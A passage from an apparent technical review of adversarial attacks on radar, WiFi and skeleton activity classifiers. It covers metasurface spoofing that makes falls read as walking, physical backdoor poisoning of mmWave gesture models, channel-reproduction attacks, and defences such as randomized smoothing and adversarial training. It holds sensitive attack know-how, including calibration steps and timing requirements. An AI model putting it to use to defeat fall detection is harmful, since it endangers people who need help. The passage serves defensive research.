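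This is the strongest digital result on radar, because the attacker needs neither the model's internals nor the recording under attack. Distillation requires access to the target's outputs. A burglar would not normally have that access, but could buy the same product and query it instead. The voxel results appear to be the main evidence on point clouds of people. They are hard to turn into a physical attack because the perturbation changes the processed data and need not correspond to whole points.

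To deliver a universal perturbation by radio, the attacker would have to reproduce its pattern of echoes at the right distances and angles, starting when the classifier's window starts. Because the person moves while the pattern stays fixed, its effect on each cell would depend on how the added echoes combine with those from the body. A fixed pattern may work better on fitness exercises than on a fall, because exercises are repetitive and people tend to do them in one place.

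### Ordinary disturbances

Radar classifiers can also fail without an attack. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues found in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification* (2024) that two convolutional networks were sensitive to small shifts in time, which barely change the meaning of a recording. The networks were also extremely vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Training on shifted and perturbed examples reduced both problems.

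Zhou and colleagues tested nine kinds of disturbance on two sets of spectrograms. One set covers six indoor activities, including falls, and the other covers swimming, floating and struggling in water. The disturbances altered the time axis, the speed axis or the intensity. For example, they compressed the speed axis to imitate people moving at an angle to the radar. Someone walking at 60 degrees to the radar's line of sight appears to move at half their true speed, so an everyday change of direction can alter a spectrogram far more than an adversarial perturbation.

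Disturbances to speed and intensity reduced accuracy on both datasets. Noise and disturbances to the time axis reduced accuracy less for indoor activities than for those in water. This may be because each indoor sample was a complete ten-second recording, while the swimming samples were short fragments that often cut a stroke in half.

To compare training methods, Zhou and colleagues divided each model's error rate under each disturbance by that of a normally trained ResNet-18 under the same disturbance. The table shows the average of this ratio over the nine disturbances, so a value below 1 means fewer errors than normal training. All the models are versions of ResNet-18.

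| Training or input | Accuracy without disturbance (indoor / water) | Relative error with disturbances (indoor / water) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 95.8% / 88.7% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 94.8% / 87.2% | 0.73 / 0.78 |
| Random masking and time-warping | 95.8% / 90.9% | 0.70 / 0.73 |
| Adversarial training, masking, warping and image changes | 93.8% / 88.4% | 0.79 / 0.68 |
| Cadence-velocity diagram as input | 93.5% / 78.5% | 1.30 / 1.71 |

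Adversarial training therefore helps against ordinary disturbances. On the indoor data, it cut errors under added noise by 63% but raised them by 17% when part of the recording was missing. Random masking and time-warping helped slightly more on average and did not reduce accuracy on undisturbed recordings, so there is little reason to choose adversarial training for ordinary disturbances alone. Zhou and colleagues did not attack the trained models, so their results don't show which method protects better against an attacker.

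The last row seems to contradict Czerkawski and colleagues. A cadence-velocity diagram comes from a further Fourier transform along the time axis and shows how often each speed recurs. Czerkawski and colleagues found that models using it resisted adversarial perturbations better, while Zhou and colleagues found that it made disturbances more harmful. Both findings can be right, because the first team tested deliberately chosen changes and the second tested ordinary ones. The diagram suits regular movements such as walking, but incomplete movements have no clear rhythm, which probably explains the poor results on swimming fragments.

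Zhou and colleagues also found that ResNet-18 often relied on the background of the spectrogram. It seemed to recognise floating by the amount of background in the spectrogram rather than by movement. This could help a physical attacker, who could brighten the background without having to cancel a strong echo from the body.

### Attacks through a real radar

No published experiment appears to have computed a perturbation against a normally trained radar activity classifier and then delivered it with a real transmitter or reflector. Researchers have done this with WiFi, but the closest radar work either attacks a different task or changes the classifier first.

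*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (Dorje, Madden and colleagues, 2026) studies scanners like those that screen airport passengers. The attacker sends a copy of the scanner's chirp and chooses its strength and phase for each position of the moving sensor. The attack computes gradients through the whole imaging process back to the transmitted signal, so it considers only images the attacker's transmitter could create. Moderate power was enough to hide or alter objects in the image.

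To make the false echo appear at the right distance, the attacker has to shift the chirp's frequency by

δ = S(τ − τ_A),

where S is the chirp's slope, τ is the delay of the true echo and τ_A is the delay of the attacker's signal on its way to the scanner. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds puts the false echo 1.5 metres from where it should be. Control of the phase is far more demanding, since a tenth of a cycle at 77 GHz lasts only 1.3 picoseconds. Dorje and colleagues recorded real scanning and attack signals but combined them in simulation, because cheap radar hardware can't synchronise two devices closely enough. According to them, the few real attacks on chirp radars used custom-built equipment and only changed the apparent location of simple targets.

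A passive reflector avoids the synchronisation problem because it returns the radar's own chirp. Bi, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition*, taped a metal plate about the size of a credit card to people making hand gestures. The plate triggered a backdoor, so the attack also depended on poisoned training data. This attack changed some of the heat maps as well as the labels, whereas Singha and colleagues' earlier poisoning study changed only labels.

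Bi and colleagues simulated the echoes from a moving body to find where a plate would most change the network's internal features while changing the heat maps little. They chose one position for the whole gesture because a person can't move the plate to the best position for each frame. In a room not in the original training data, the model gave the attacker's chosen label in more than 80% of attempts when the two gestures were mirror images, such as push and pull. For less similar gestures, the rate was above 60% or 70%, depending on the pair. Hiding the plate under clothing made almost no difference.

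These rates required heavy poisoning, with an injection rate of 40%. Accuracy on gestures without the plate also fell, from 99% for the clean model to between 90 and 95%, which an operator might notice. When neither the position nor the choice of frames was optimised, the success rate in one comparison dropped from 84% to 48%.

Bi and colleagues describe physical adversarial signals against wireless activity recognition as an "unaddressed challenge". This overlooks the attacks on WiFi but seems accurate for radar. They don't report how a model trained only on clean data responds to someone wearing the plate. Such a model would probably be much harder to fool with the plate than with a digital attack, because the attacker can choose only the plate's position, size and orientation, whereas a digital attack on the gesture frames of Ozbulak and colleagues can set 504,000 values. Researchers could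 use the same simulator to search for a plate position that fools a clean model, then test it with real people to see how much of the digital attacks' success carries over to a physical attack.

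## The difference between a perturbed activity and a fabricated one

Most of the attacks described so far work because the classifier makes a mistake. An attacker can also give the sensor the signal of an activity that isn't taking place. Kortz and colleagues call such a false measurement a physical deepfake. Because it matches what the sensor would record if the activity were real, it deceives "even an ideal inference function". They distinguish it from an adversarial perturbation, which keeps the measurement close to that of the true event and exploits a weakness in the classifier.

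Geng and colleagues had earlier distinguished the two by layer, with spoofing targeting the physical signal and adversarial attacks targeting the algorithm. Some attacks fit both categories. The altered packets of Li and colleagues, for instance, act on the physical signal but were computed against a classifier. The newer definition avoids this overlap because it depends only on which event the final measurement resembles.

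### Three levels of success

Let M(c) be the measurement that an attacker produces with a manipulation c, and M(X̃) the measurement of the activity the attacker wants to fake. As before, Φ computes the features and g assigns the label. Kortz and colleagues define three levels of success, from weakest to strongest:

1. **Label:** g(Φ(M(c))) = g(Φ(M(X̃))). The classifier gives the label it would give to the real activity.
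2. **Features:** Φ(M(c)) ≈ Φ(M(X̃)). The features match too, so other classifiers that use the same features should also be fooled.
3. **Measurement:** D(M(c), M(X̃)) ≤ θ. The measurements differ by no more than a tolerance θ, so any features computed from them should match.

θ is the distance that 99% of repeated measurements of an unchanging scene stay within. A check on distance alone therefore can't reject a successful fabrication without also rejecting 1% of genuine repeats. Checking the pattern of the errors might work better, because an attack's errors may not be random like noise. Strictly, a fabrication is undetectable only if its errors also follow the same pattern as the noise.

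### Four test cases

When an actor performs a fall, the body really drops to the floor, so the measurement is genuine and "fall" is a reasonable label. Only the conclusion that someone needs help is wrong. A better classifier may not catch a good actor. However, a staged fall isn't a fabrication in the sense of Kortz and colleagues, who assume that the attacker can't stage the real event.

Whether a moving reflector counts as a fabricated walk depends on the sensor. A metal sheet on a motorised cart can move at the speed of a person's torso, which may reproduce all the relevant features for a sensor that measures only one overall speed. A radar that can resolve swinging arms and legs would record only the cart's steady speed, without the limb movements of a real walk.

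An attacker with access to the software path can replay a recording, replacing the live data with an exact copy of an earlier walk. This succeeds at all three levels without any machine learning. Kortz and colleagues describe their attack as the radio-channel equivalent of a replay.

A small computed change that hides a real fall is an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Most of the evidence of the fall is still in the measurement, and a better classifier could use it. GRAW's output is not clearly a perturbed activity or a fabricated one, because its perturbation is several times larger than the effect of the movement but doesn't reproduce another activity.

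### Adding a signal and removing one

An attacker may want the system to report an activity when nothing is happening (fabrication), miss a real activity (hiding), or report a different activity from the real one (replacement). Researchers used sound to fabricate steps on a Fitbit.

The difference matters because an outside attacker can add to a radio signal but can't simply delete part of it. The WiFi channel during an attack is

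H = H_static + H_event + H_attack,

where H_event comes from any real movement. To succeed at the level of the measurement, the attacker's part has to be approximately:

- H_walk to fabricate a walk in an empty room,
- −H_fall to hide a fall,
- H_walk − H_fall to replace a fall with a walk.

An attacker can prepare the first in advance. The other two require the attacker to cancel a movement while it happens. If the cancelling signal has the right strength but a phase error of φ, the remaining signal is 2 sin(φ/2) times as strong as the original, so an error above 60 degrees makes the trace of the movement stronger. At 5.57 GHz, 60 degrees corresponds to a 9-millimetre change in path length, which a hand moving at 1 m/s can cause in less than 5 milliseconds.

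Attackers who only need a wrong label don't have to cancel the real movement's signal exactly. They can bury the movement under a stronger false one, or keep it below the level at which the detector responds. *RIStealth* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a metasurface to hide people from a WiFi intrusion detector. It weakened the signs of motion and raised the threshold that motion has to exceed, cutting the detection rate from 95.1% to 16.4%. Hunt's MadRadar attacks on car radars can effectively remove detected objects or move them.

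### Imitating a person to a radar

Nallabolu, Rodriguez and Li (2023), in *Emulation and Malicious Attacks to Doppler and FMCW Radars for Human Sensing*, built devices that fake a human echo. The simplest one attacks a Doppler radar, which transmits a constant frequency f and measures speed but not distance. The device receives this signal, shifts it by the frequencies in a recording of someone walking, and sends it back. The radar subtracts its own frequency and is left with the recording:

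(f + f_walk) − f = f_walk.

Nallabolu and colleagues recorded a person walking away from the radar, then replayed the recording from 2.5 metres away. The two spectrograms were very similar. Swapping the recording's two channels made the walker seem to approach. The team compared the spectrograms by eye and did not test an activity classifier, but one that reads such spectrograms would probably label both as walking.

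They faked only a motionless, breathing person against a radar that transmits chirps. Rodriguez, Wang and Li had already imitated breathing and heartbeat with a similar phase shifter in *Spoofing Attacks to Radar Motion Sensors with Portable RF Devices*. The newer device sends back the radar's own chirps, as a passive reflector would, so it doesn't have to be synchronised with the radar. It returns each chirp with a slightly different phase, and a phase range of 50 degrees at 5.9 GHz corresponds to a chest movement of about 3.5 millimetres.

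The device's electronics delayed the signal, so the false person appeared 2.4 metres from the radar although the device was only 1.5 metres away. The attack also worked through a 25-centimetre wall. It defeated two methods of telling people from furniture, though one required the team to vary the echo's strength as well as its phase.

A walking person is harder to fake for a chirp radar, because distance and speed have to change consistently with each other and the limbs have to move at different speeds. Nallabolu and colleagues leave this case to future work. Their radar operated near 5.8 GHz, and they note that cheap components for the millimetre-wave band between 57 and 64 GHz are scarce. Their experiments are strong evidence that someone can fake a walk for a simple motion sensor, but much weaker evidence about the millimetre-wave radars that recognise activities.

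Passive tags need no transmitter. MetaWave (2023) uses metasurface tags against car radar, according to *A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). But a surface with a fixed pattern can't change its reflection over time, so someone or something would have to move it to imitate a walk.

### False movement in WiFi signals

In *WiAdv*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked Widar3.0, a system that recognises hand gestures from WiFi. Their attack uses radios that transmit and receive at the same time to forward WiFi signals so that they mimic reflections from a moving body. Its average success rate was over 70%, but this is weak evidence about whole-body activities.

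*RISiren* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) attacks fall detection with a 35-centimetre square metasurface. The surface switches between two patterns, one that reflects strongly towards the receiver and one that reflects very little. If a full cycle takes 50 milliseconds, the channel varies at 20 Hz, and the spectrogram shows a frequency that a moving body could also produce. A genetic algorithm repeatedly varies and selects candidate timings until the frequencies follow those of a person walking.

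In the RISiren experiment, seven volunteers acted falls near a pair of ordinary WiFi devices, with the surface 1 metre from the transmitter. Each of the five published recognition methods the team rebuilt labelled more than 94% of the attacked falls as "walking". Kortz and colleagues cite RISiren as an attack that simulates falls, but here the falls were real movements and the surface imitated walking. The experiment is therefore evidence that an attack can replace one activity with another, which is the more dangerous case for someone who needs help.

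The surface has to be close to the devices. Average success fell to 67% at 7 metres and 10% at 10 metres. Jiang and colleagues also describe a version that stays off until a small sensor detects movement. The attacker then wouldn't have to imitate a walk all day, but the sensor would have to react within the fraction of a second that a fall lasts.

*The Battle of Metasurfaces* repeated the attack without any real movement in the room and obtained spectrograms that closely resembled those of walking and standing up. This shows that the method can also fabricate features, but the paper doesn't report how a classifier labelled these spectrograms. A second surface, controlled by the victim, suppressed the false signal.

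Jiang and colleagues call the interference almost indistinguishable from natural reflections, partly because packet loss and the correlation between subcarriers stayed in the normal range. But when Kortz and colleagues plotted the raw channel, they found a rectangular pattern, because the surface, unlike a body, jumps between two states. RISiren thus succeeds at the label level and roughly at the feature level, but not at the measurement level. A defender who looks at the raw channel could detect the attack without new hardware.

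### Reproducing the whole channel

Kortz and colleagues set out to remove such traces by copying the channel itself. Their metasurface measures 36 by 25 centimetres and has 256 elements, each of which reflects the signal either unchanged or with its sign reversed. If Hₗ is the path through element l, the surface adds

H_attack = ±H₁ ± H₂ ± … ± H₂₅₆.

There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, combinations of signs. The attacker can't try them all, and neighbouring elements also influence each other, so the sum is only approximate. The attack therefore uses a learned model of the surface:

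1. The attacker records a real activity.
2. The surface runs through thousands of known patterns while the attacker measures the channel. A neural network learns to predict the channel from the pattern.
3. For each moment of the recording, a gradient search finds a pattern whose predicted channel matches the recorded one.
4. The surface plays the patterns back at the speed of the original recording.

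This resembles a surrogate attack, but the surrogate models the surface and the room instead of the victim's classifier. Training from scratch took about 30,000 measurements. A network already trained on a similar layout needed fewer than 1,000 after the receiver moved slightly. The search takes about 3.5 seconds per moment on a high-end graphics card, but the attacker can prepare everything in advance.

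In the laboratory, the team copied recordings of a person walking, clapping and sitting down. The error, measured as a share of the channel's total energy, was between −37.3 and −36.3 dB for one antenna pair at one frequency, close to the −41.1 dB difference between repeated measurements. For clapping, the error rose to −26.7 dB when each pattern had to match 16 antenna pairs across 160 MHz at once. That copy missed the strict criterion but still followed the rough shape of the event.

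The attacker normally can't see the victim's measurements, so the main practical problem is learning how the surface affects them. Kortz and colleagues tested five settings:

| Attacker's access | Source of knowledge about the channel | What the attack reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the transmitter | Measures the same channel in the opposite direction | Walking, clapping and sitting down, in the laboratory |
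| Overhears WiFi feedback | Reads the devices' unencrypted channel reports | Breathing, at 9.8 to 10.2 breaths a minute for a target of 10 |
| Builds a replica | Measures a copy of the victim's setup in another room | Five activities |
| Places an eavesdropping antenna | Measures at the mirror image of the victim's antenna | Five activities |
| Visits the room once | Records how an object reflects and copies it elsewhere | Three metal-covered or metal objects |

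The feedback in the second row is the set of reports that WiFi devices exchange so that a transmitter can aim its signal. Some sensing systems use these reports as input, so an eavesdropper receives the same data that the victim's software analyses. The attack fooled three published breathing estimators, although it was not designed for any of them.

### The 58% and 34% results

Only the replica and eavesdropping-antenna settings were tested on activity recognition. The victim system used a single link between two cheap WiFi devices, with a bandwidth of 20 MHz. After software removed the static part of the signal, a small convolutional network was trained on 30 recordings each of clapping, jumping, sitting down, walking and waving. It classified 92.0% of genuine recordings correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

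| Input to the classifier | Eavesdropping antenna | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's genuine recordings | 90.7% | 46.7% |
| Fabrications made from them | 58.0% | 34.0% |
| The same fabrications in scrambled order | 19.3% | 20.7% |

Each figure is the share that received the intended label. Scrambling keeps the signal's strength but destroys the movement, so the last row shows that the classifier responded to the imitated movement and not just to a strong disturbance.

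The replica attack's much weaker result comes mostly from its recordings, which the attacker made in another room. The classifier recognised fewer than half of them even before the surface was involved. In both settings, the classifier beat guessing by a little over half as much on the fabrications as on the genuine recordings. The average errors were also nearly the same, at −14.5 dB with the antenna and −14.7 dB with the replica. The replica result is less certain because its standard deviation across five training runs was 13.4 percentage points.

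These errors are large for an attack meant to reproduce the measurement. An error of −14.5 dB is about 19% of the channel's amplitude. If a subcarrier averages 20 units and movement varies it by about 2, the typical error is almost 4 units. Part of this error may be constant and so be removed with the static signal, but the rest appeared in the spectrograms as noise. This noise hid slow movements such as sitting down, which the classifier often labelled as clapping or walking.

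Using ordinary WiFi devices, Kortz and colleagues fooled an activity classifier more than half the time in the better setting, but they did not produce measurements across the full band that an ideal classifier would have to accept. They came much closer in the laboratory, on small parts of the channel. They argue that the strict criterion understates the threat because two real walks differ by far more than measurement noise. This argument is reasonable for a classifier that has to accept many kinds of walk, but not for a separate check for noise that no walk would produce.

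### When nobody is moving

The method assumes that the room stays the same between calibration and attack. If a chair or one of the devices moves, the attacker has to measure again. This is possible for an attacker who controls the transmitter or has access to the feedback, but difficult for one who uses a replica. The attacker also needs a recording of the desired activity and has to place the surface near the sensing devices. In the main laboratory setup, the surface was 20 centimetres from the transmitting antennas. A larger one could be further away but would be harder to conceal.

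Kortz and colleagues assume that no real activity takes place during the attack. If someone falls while the surface is adding the signal of a walk, the received signal contains both. The person's body also changes the paths to and from the surface, so the prepared patterns no longer have the calculated effect.

| Method | Fabricate an activity | Hide an activity | Replace an activity |
|---|---|---|---|
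| Substituting the data in software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replaying a walk to a Doppler radar | Spectrograms match | Does not remove the real echo | Not tested |
| Switching a surface between two patterns | Spectrograms match | Not tested | Over 94% of acted falls labelled "walking" |
| Weakening signs of motion with a surface | Not the aim | Detection cut from 95.1% to 16.4% | Not the aim |
| Reproducing the channel with a surface | 34% and 58% given the intended label | Does not remove the real signal | Not tested |
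| Sending altered WiFi packets | Not tested | Not tested | 90.5% given the chosen label |

Fabrication can still conceal an emergency if the sign of it is a lack of movement. A false breathing signal could make an empty bed seem occupied or, in principle, hide that a patient has stopped breathing. After a fall, a person may lie still for a long time, and a fabricated walk could mislead a system that waits for stillness before raising the alarm. No one appears to have tested this, but the attacker would not have to counteract the half second of rapid movement, which is the hardest part of hiding a fall.

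These attacks also remain largely a laboratory matter. Chen and colleagues write that publicly documented security incidents involving metasurfaces outside research are limited.

### Why a better classifier may not help

A better classifier can't distinguish a fabricated activity from a real one if its output depends only on the measurement it receives and an attacker can produce the same measurement as the real activity. For example, a classifier that labels a real walk correctly must also label the fabricated one "walking", even with more training data or a larger network.

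Probabilities don't offer a way out either. By Bayes' rule,

P(real | M) / P(fake | M) = [P(M | real) / P(M | fake)] × [P(real) / P(fake)].

If a real walk and a fabrication are equally likely to produce M, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the measurement provides no evidence about which occurred. If one in a hundred such measurements comes from an attacker, even the best possible system can only report a 99% probability that someone is walking, and it will be wrong about the fabricated one.

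The second premise is the weak point. RISiren leaves a rectangular pattern, and the fabrications on ordinary WiFi devices contain extra noise, so the first ratio isn't 1 for either. A model that looks for these traces might well detect both attacks, though it would stop working as attackers came closer to an exact copy.

Some improvements in classifiers could help the attacker. The replica attack was less effective because the victim's classifier worked badly on recordings from another room. Manufacturers want classifiers that work in any room, and such a classifier would probably accept more of the replica's fabrications. A classifier trained to ignore small deviations from a normal walk may also be more likely to accept an imperfect imitation.

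Better measurements are more promising, because they make the second premise harder to satisfy. In the laboratory setup, 16 antenna pairs and 129 frequencies give 2,064 complex numbers at each moment, and the attacker has only 256 two-way switches to match them with. Many of these numbers are closely related, so the real imbalance is smaller, but Kortz and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often as they added antennas and bandwidth. Lower noise also helps the defender because it reduces the tolerance θ. With enough noise, the attack's success rate approached 100%. The activity tests used one link with a narrow bandwidth, which is close to the easiest case for an attacker.

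Placing receivers in different locations also makes the attack harder, since one surface has to deceive all of them at once. RISiren's average success was still above 50% with three receivers and fell further with five. An attacker could add more surfaces, but each would need its own hiding place and calibration. The victim could also switch to frequencies that the surface can't control.

Adding a different type of sensor gives the attacker a second signal to fake, but attackers can sometimes do this. He (2024) generated fake WiFi signals synchronised with spoofed video, and the signals significantly reduced the accuracy of systems that use WiFi to check whether a video is genuine.

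## Robust training and certified guarantees

A better classifier can't reject a perfect fabrication, but it may resist a perturbation, because the measurement still contains most of the evidence of the real activity. Researchers support claims of robustness with either measurements or proofs. Measured robustness is the accuracy that remains under the attacks tried so far. A stronger attack could lower it, so it is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. Certified robustness is a proof that no perturbation below a stated size changes the label. It gives a lower limit on worst-case accuracy that holds even against new attacks within that size.

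An input change δ can move the score of the linear fall detector with 384 inputs by at most ‖w‖ · ‖δ‖, where w is the list of weights and both norms are ℓ2. Every weight has size 0.05, so ‖w‖ = 0.05 × √384 ≈ 0.98. A fall that scores 1 is therefore certified to keep its label under every change with a norm below 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02. Random noise of 0.1 per input has a norm of 1.96, almost twice the certified limit, but hardly affects the score.

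Deep networks don't allow such a simple calculation, so designers either train them against attacks and measure their robustness, or modify the classifier so they can certify it.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training minimises the loss on the recordings themselves. Adversarial training minimises it on the worst perturbed version of each recording:

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

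Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is an attack, usually PGD, and the outer minimisation is normal training on the perturbed inputs it produces. The attack has to run again for every batch, so with 100 attack steps each update takes roughly 100 times as much computation.

PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a model can learn to resist the training attack and still fail against a stronger one. The designer also has to choose the norm and the budget ε before training, and the training gives no assurance against perturbations outside them.

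### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier f into a new one, g, that takes a vote. The software adds random noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy with f, and returns the most common label:

g(x) = arg max_c P( f(x + η) = c ), with η ~ N(0, σ²I).

Let p_A be a lower bound on the top label's share of the votes and p_B an upper bound on the runner-up's. The label of g then can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

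R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

A perturbation δ shifts the whole distribution of noisy copies, but if δ is small compared with σ, the shifted distribution still mostly overlaps the original. The proof uses this overlap to show that, in the worst case, the top label's share falls from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, a perturbation of norm 0.25 leaves the top label with at least 91% of the noisy copies. At a norm of 0.58, its share could fall to 50% and another label could tie with it, so the certified radius R is 0.58.

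The software estimates these shares from a limited number of copies. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the 95% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.997, which caps R at about 2.75σ. More noise raises the cap but makes every recording harder to classify.

### Defences that hide their gradients

A defence can stop an attack without making the classifier any more robust. For example, rounding every input to the nearest 0.1 makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't use it to find a perturbation. The attack fails, but perturbations that change the label may be as common as before.

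Researchers therefore test defences with adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence uses rounding, the attacker can apply it when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. BASAR needs no gradients because it uses only predicted labels. Another sign of hidden gradients is that a nominally weaker attack does better than a stronger one.

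The 2026 survey by Kurniawan and colleagues reports that current defences lose 6 to 23% in performance under adaptive attacks. Certified methods lose the least, but they reduce accuracy on clean data by 15 to 30%. The skeleton results below suggest that the 6 to 23% range is too low.

### Skeletons

Zheng and colleagues (2020) adapted randomized smoothing to work with an already trained model. The defence makes 50 noisy copies of a sequence, smooths each along the time axis with a filter five or seven frames wide, and adds up the model's outputs. Because neighbouring frames resemble each other, the filter removes much of the noise and part of the perturbation.

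With the defence, HCN kept an accuracy of 51 to 62% on NTU60 under untargeted attack, and 2s-AGCN kept 40 to 51%. Without the defence or an attack, the two models score between 87 and 95%. However, the team computed its perturbations against the undefended models, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who knows about the noise and the filter. For HCN, the team also certified about half of the sequences at a radius of 0.5, which lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 20%. That radius is large enough to be useful, since the team's untargeted attacks on HCN had an average norm of about 0.3.

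In a later comparison, *Defending Black-Box Skeleton-Based Human Activity Classifiers* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reported a worse result for the same defence. SMART, run for 1,000 steps, succeeded on 100% of NTU60 sequences for all four models. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because SMART has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, but it shows that the certificate offers little protection against an attacker who can exceed the certified radius.

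Adversarial training did no better against SMART, but it cut the success rate of CIASA, which has a fixed perturbation limit, from 98% to 54% against MS-G3D. It also lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for MS-G3D and 4 for ST-GCN.

Wang and colleagues proposed BEAT (Bayesian energy-based adversarial training), which leaves the trained classifier unchanged and attaches five small networks to its output. Each network adds a correction to the classifier's scores g(x), and the system averages the five results. BEAT trains on perturbed movements and treats a movement as more likely the closer its bone lengths, positions, velocities and accelerations are to the original's. It samples the five sets of weights from a distribution instead of looking for a single best set, on the theory that an attacker will find it harder to cross several different decision boundaries at once.

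Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of its level under normal training. On NTU60, the SMART attack's success rate fell from almost 100% to 63% against ST-GCN and 32% against MS-G3D. Against SGN, the success rate was 96% with one attached network, but fell to 40% with five and 27% with seven.

Wang and colleagues found that the average gradient approaches zero as the number of networks grows, and they regard this as a source of robustness. But it is also a reason to doubt this gain, because a vanishing gradient can make gradient attacks fail even when label-changing perturbations still exist. Their adaptive attack averaged gradients over several nearby inputs and did at most 3.5 points better, but averaging can't help much if every gradient is close to zero. BASAR, which doesn't use gradients, still succeeded every time, though it usually had to make somewhat larger changes.

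Chen, He and colleagues (2026), a team that included both lead researchers of the BEAT study, retested BEAT in *QCLR* on three models that learn mainly from unlabelled recordings. Their attacks included APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with a loss that doesn't weaken when the model's scores shrink. On one of the models, SMART succeeded against BEAT 73% of the time, ordinary PGD 94% and APGD 100%, although APGD had half of PGD's budget and a third of its steps. BASAR needed no larger changes with BEAT than without it. The models differ from those in the original paper, but the results strongly suggest that much of BEAT's apparent robustness came from hidden gradients.

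QCLR, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, rounds each joint coordinate to the nearest 0.1 and later replaces some of the network's internal features with the closest entries from a fixed-size list. The table gives their results for one model, SkeletonCLR, on NTU60. Attack success is the share of correctly classified sequences whose classification the attack changed, and the last column is the average change in joint positions that BASAR needed.

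| Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD success | SMART success | APGD success | Change needed by BASAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 99.98% | 100% | 99.4% | 0.09 |
| Rounded features only | 73.0% | 5.9% | 3.3% | 100% | 0.06 |
| Rounded inputs only | 70.6% | 84.5% | 100% | 59.9% | 0.35 |
| Both (QCLR) | 71.0% | 6.0% | 4.1% | 54.9% | 0.36 |

The second row is a clear example of hidden gradients. When the features are rounded, APGD always succeeds with half of PGD's budget, and BASAR needs smaller changes than with no defence, even though the rounding seems to stop PGD and SMART almost completely. SMART also succeeds every time against rounded inputs. Its success rate of only 4.1% against the full defence is therefore probably due to the feature rounding, and is weak evidence that the model is robust.

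Rounding the inputs gives some protection, but less than one might expect. With a budget of 0.005, an attacker can push a coordinate across a rounding boundary only if it lies within 0.005 of one, which is true of about one coordinate in ten. Rounding removes the perturbation from the other coordinates, but each one that crosses a boundary jumps by 0.1, or 20 times the budget. In a sequence with 9,000 coordinates, the attacker could make about 900 of them jump, and the total change after rounding would have a norm of 3.0, compared with at most 0.47 before.

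Chen and colleagues used an attack that gets around the rounding when it computes gradients, which is better practice than in most of this literature. A stronger test would compute perturbations on the version with rounded inputs only and apply them to the full defence. Until somebody does this, the 55% success rate is best read as a minimum. QCLR also triples the time it takes to classify a sequence, although 433 sequences a second is still fast enough for most uses.

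### WiFi

*SecureSense* (Yang, Zou and Xie, 2022) trains a WiFi classifier to give consistent predictions for each recording and two altered versions of it, one with random noise and one with an FGSM perturbation. The training loss is the usual one for the correct label plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predicted distributions are from their average. Yang, Zou and Xie found this more stable than adding a separate loss for each perturbed version, because those losses interfered with each other during training.

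SecureSense was tested on 2,400 recordings of six activities, including falls. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 lowered the accuracy of an undefended network from 96.6% to 35.6%, and a budget of 0.3 lowered it to 4.5%. SecureSense scored 98.1% without an attack, 98.5% at 0.1 and 80.3% at 0.3. Standard adversarial training with FGSM examples reached 93.9% at 0.1 and 58.3% at 0.3.

These high scores are limited evidence of robustness because the model was trained on FGSM, the same one-step attack used to test it. The tests also included random noise and noise combined with FGSM, but no iterative attack. With an FGSM budget of 0.05, accuracy rose to 98.9%, above the score on clean data, so the attack was clearly not finding the worst case. Training on one-step perturbations is known to produce models whose gradients mislead one-step attacks. Testing with PGD, an iterative attack, would have shown whether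 that happened here.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used a much stronger attack, APGD with 200 steps from each of ten starting points at 10 dB, in the defence half of their benchmark. They trained five types of network normally, then fine-tuned them with either adversarial training or smoothing noise. The table shows averages over the five network types.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
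|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | NTU-Fi | 95.2% | 36.3% | – |
| Adversarial training | CSI-Bench | 84.4% | 9.0% | – |
| Randomized smoothing | NTU-Fi | 93.7% | 28.6% | 82.1% |
| Randomized smoothing | CSI-Bench | 77.8% | 22.5% | 39.1% |

Both defences were trained for 20 dB, but the 10 dB attack allows a perturbation about three times as large. The low scores show that strong attacks are a risk, but they are not a fair test of adversarial training, which might have done much better at 20 dB.

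Accuracy also varied widely between networks. On NTU-Fi, the standard deviation was about 41 percentage points for both defences, so some networks must have kept most of their accuracy and others almost none. A manufacturer could therefore learn more from each network's results than from the 36.3% average.

On CSI-Bench, adversarial training may not have helped. The benchmark's other averages imply that an unconstrained 10 dB attack fooled undefended networks at least 88% of the time, assuming larger budgets never reduced its success. Undefended networks would then have kept at most 12% accuracy, compared with 9.0% after adversarial training.

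For identifying people, the benchmark reports 99.9% accuracy under attack on NTU-Fi after adversarial training, but only 95.8% without an attack. Accuracy under attack cannot be higher on the same recordings, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The 99.9% figure probably counts every failed attack as a success for the model, even when the model had already misclassified the recording. The identification attacks were also targeted, so a wrong label other than the attacker's choice would count as a failed attack. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence that identification is easy to defend.

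### How 82.1% and 28.6% can both be right

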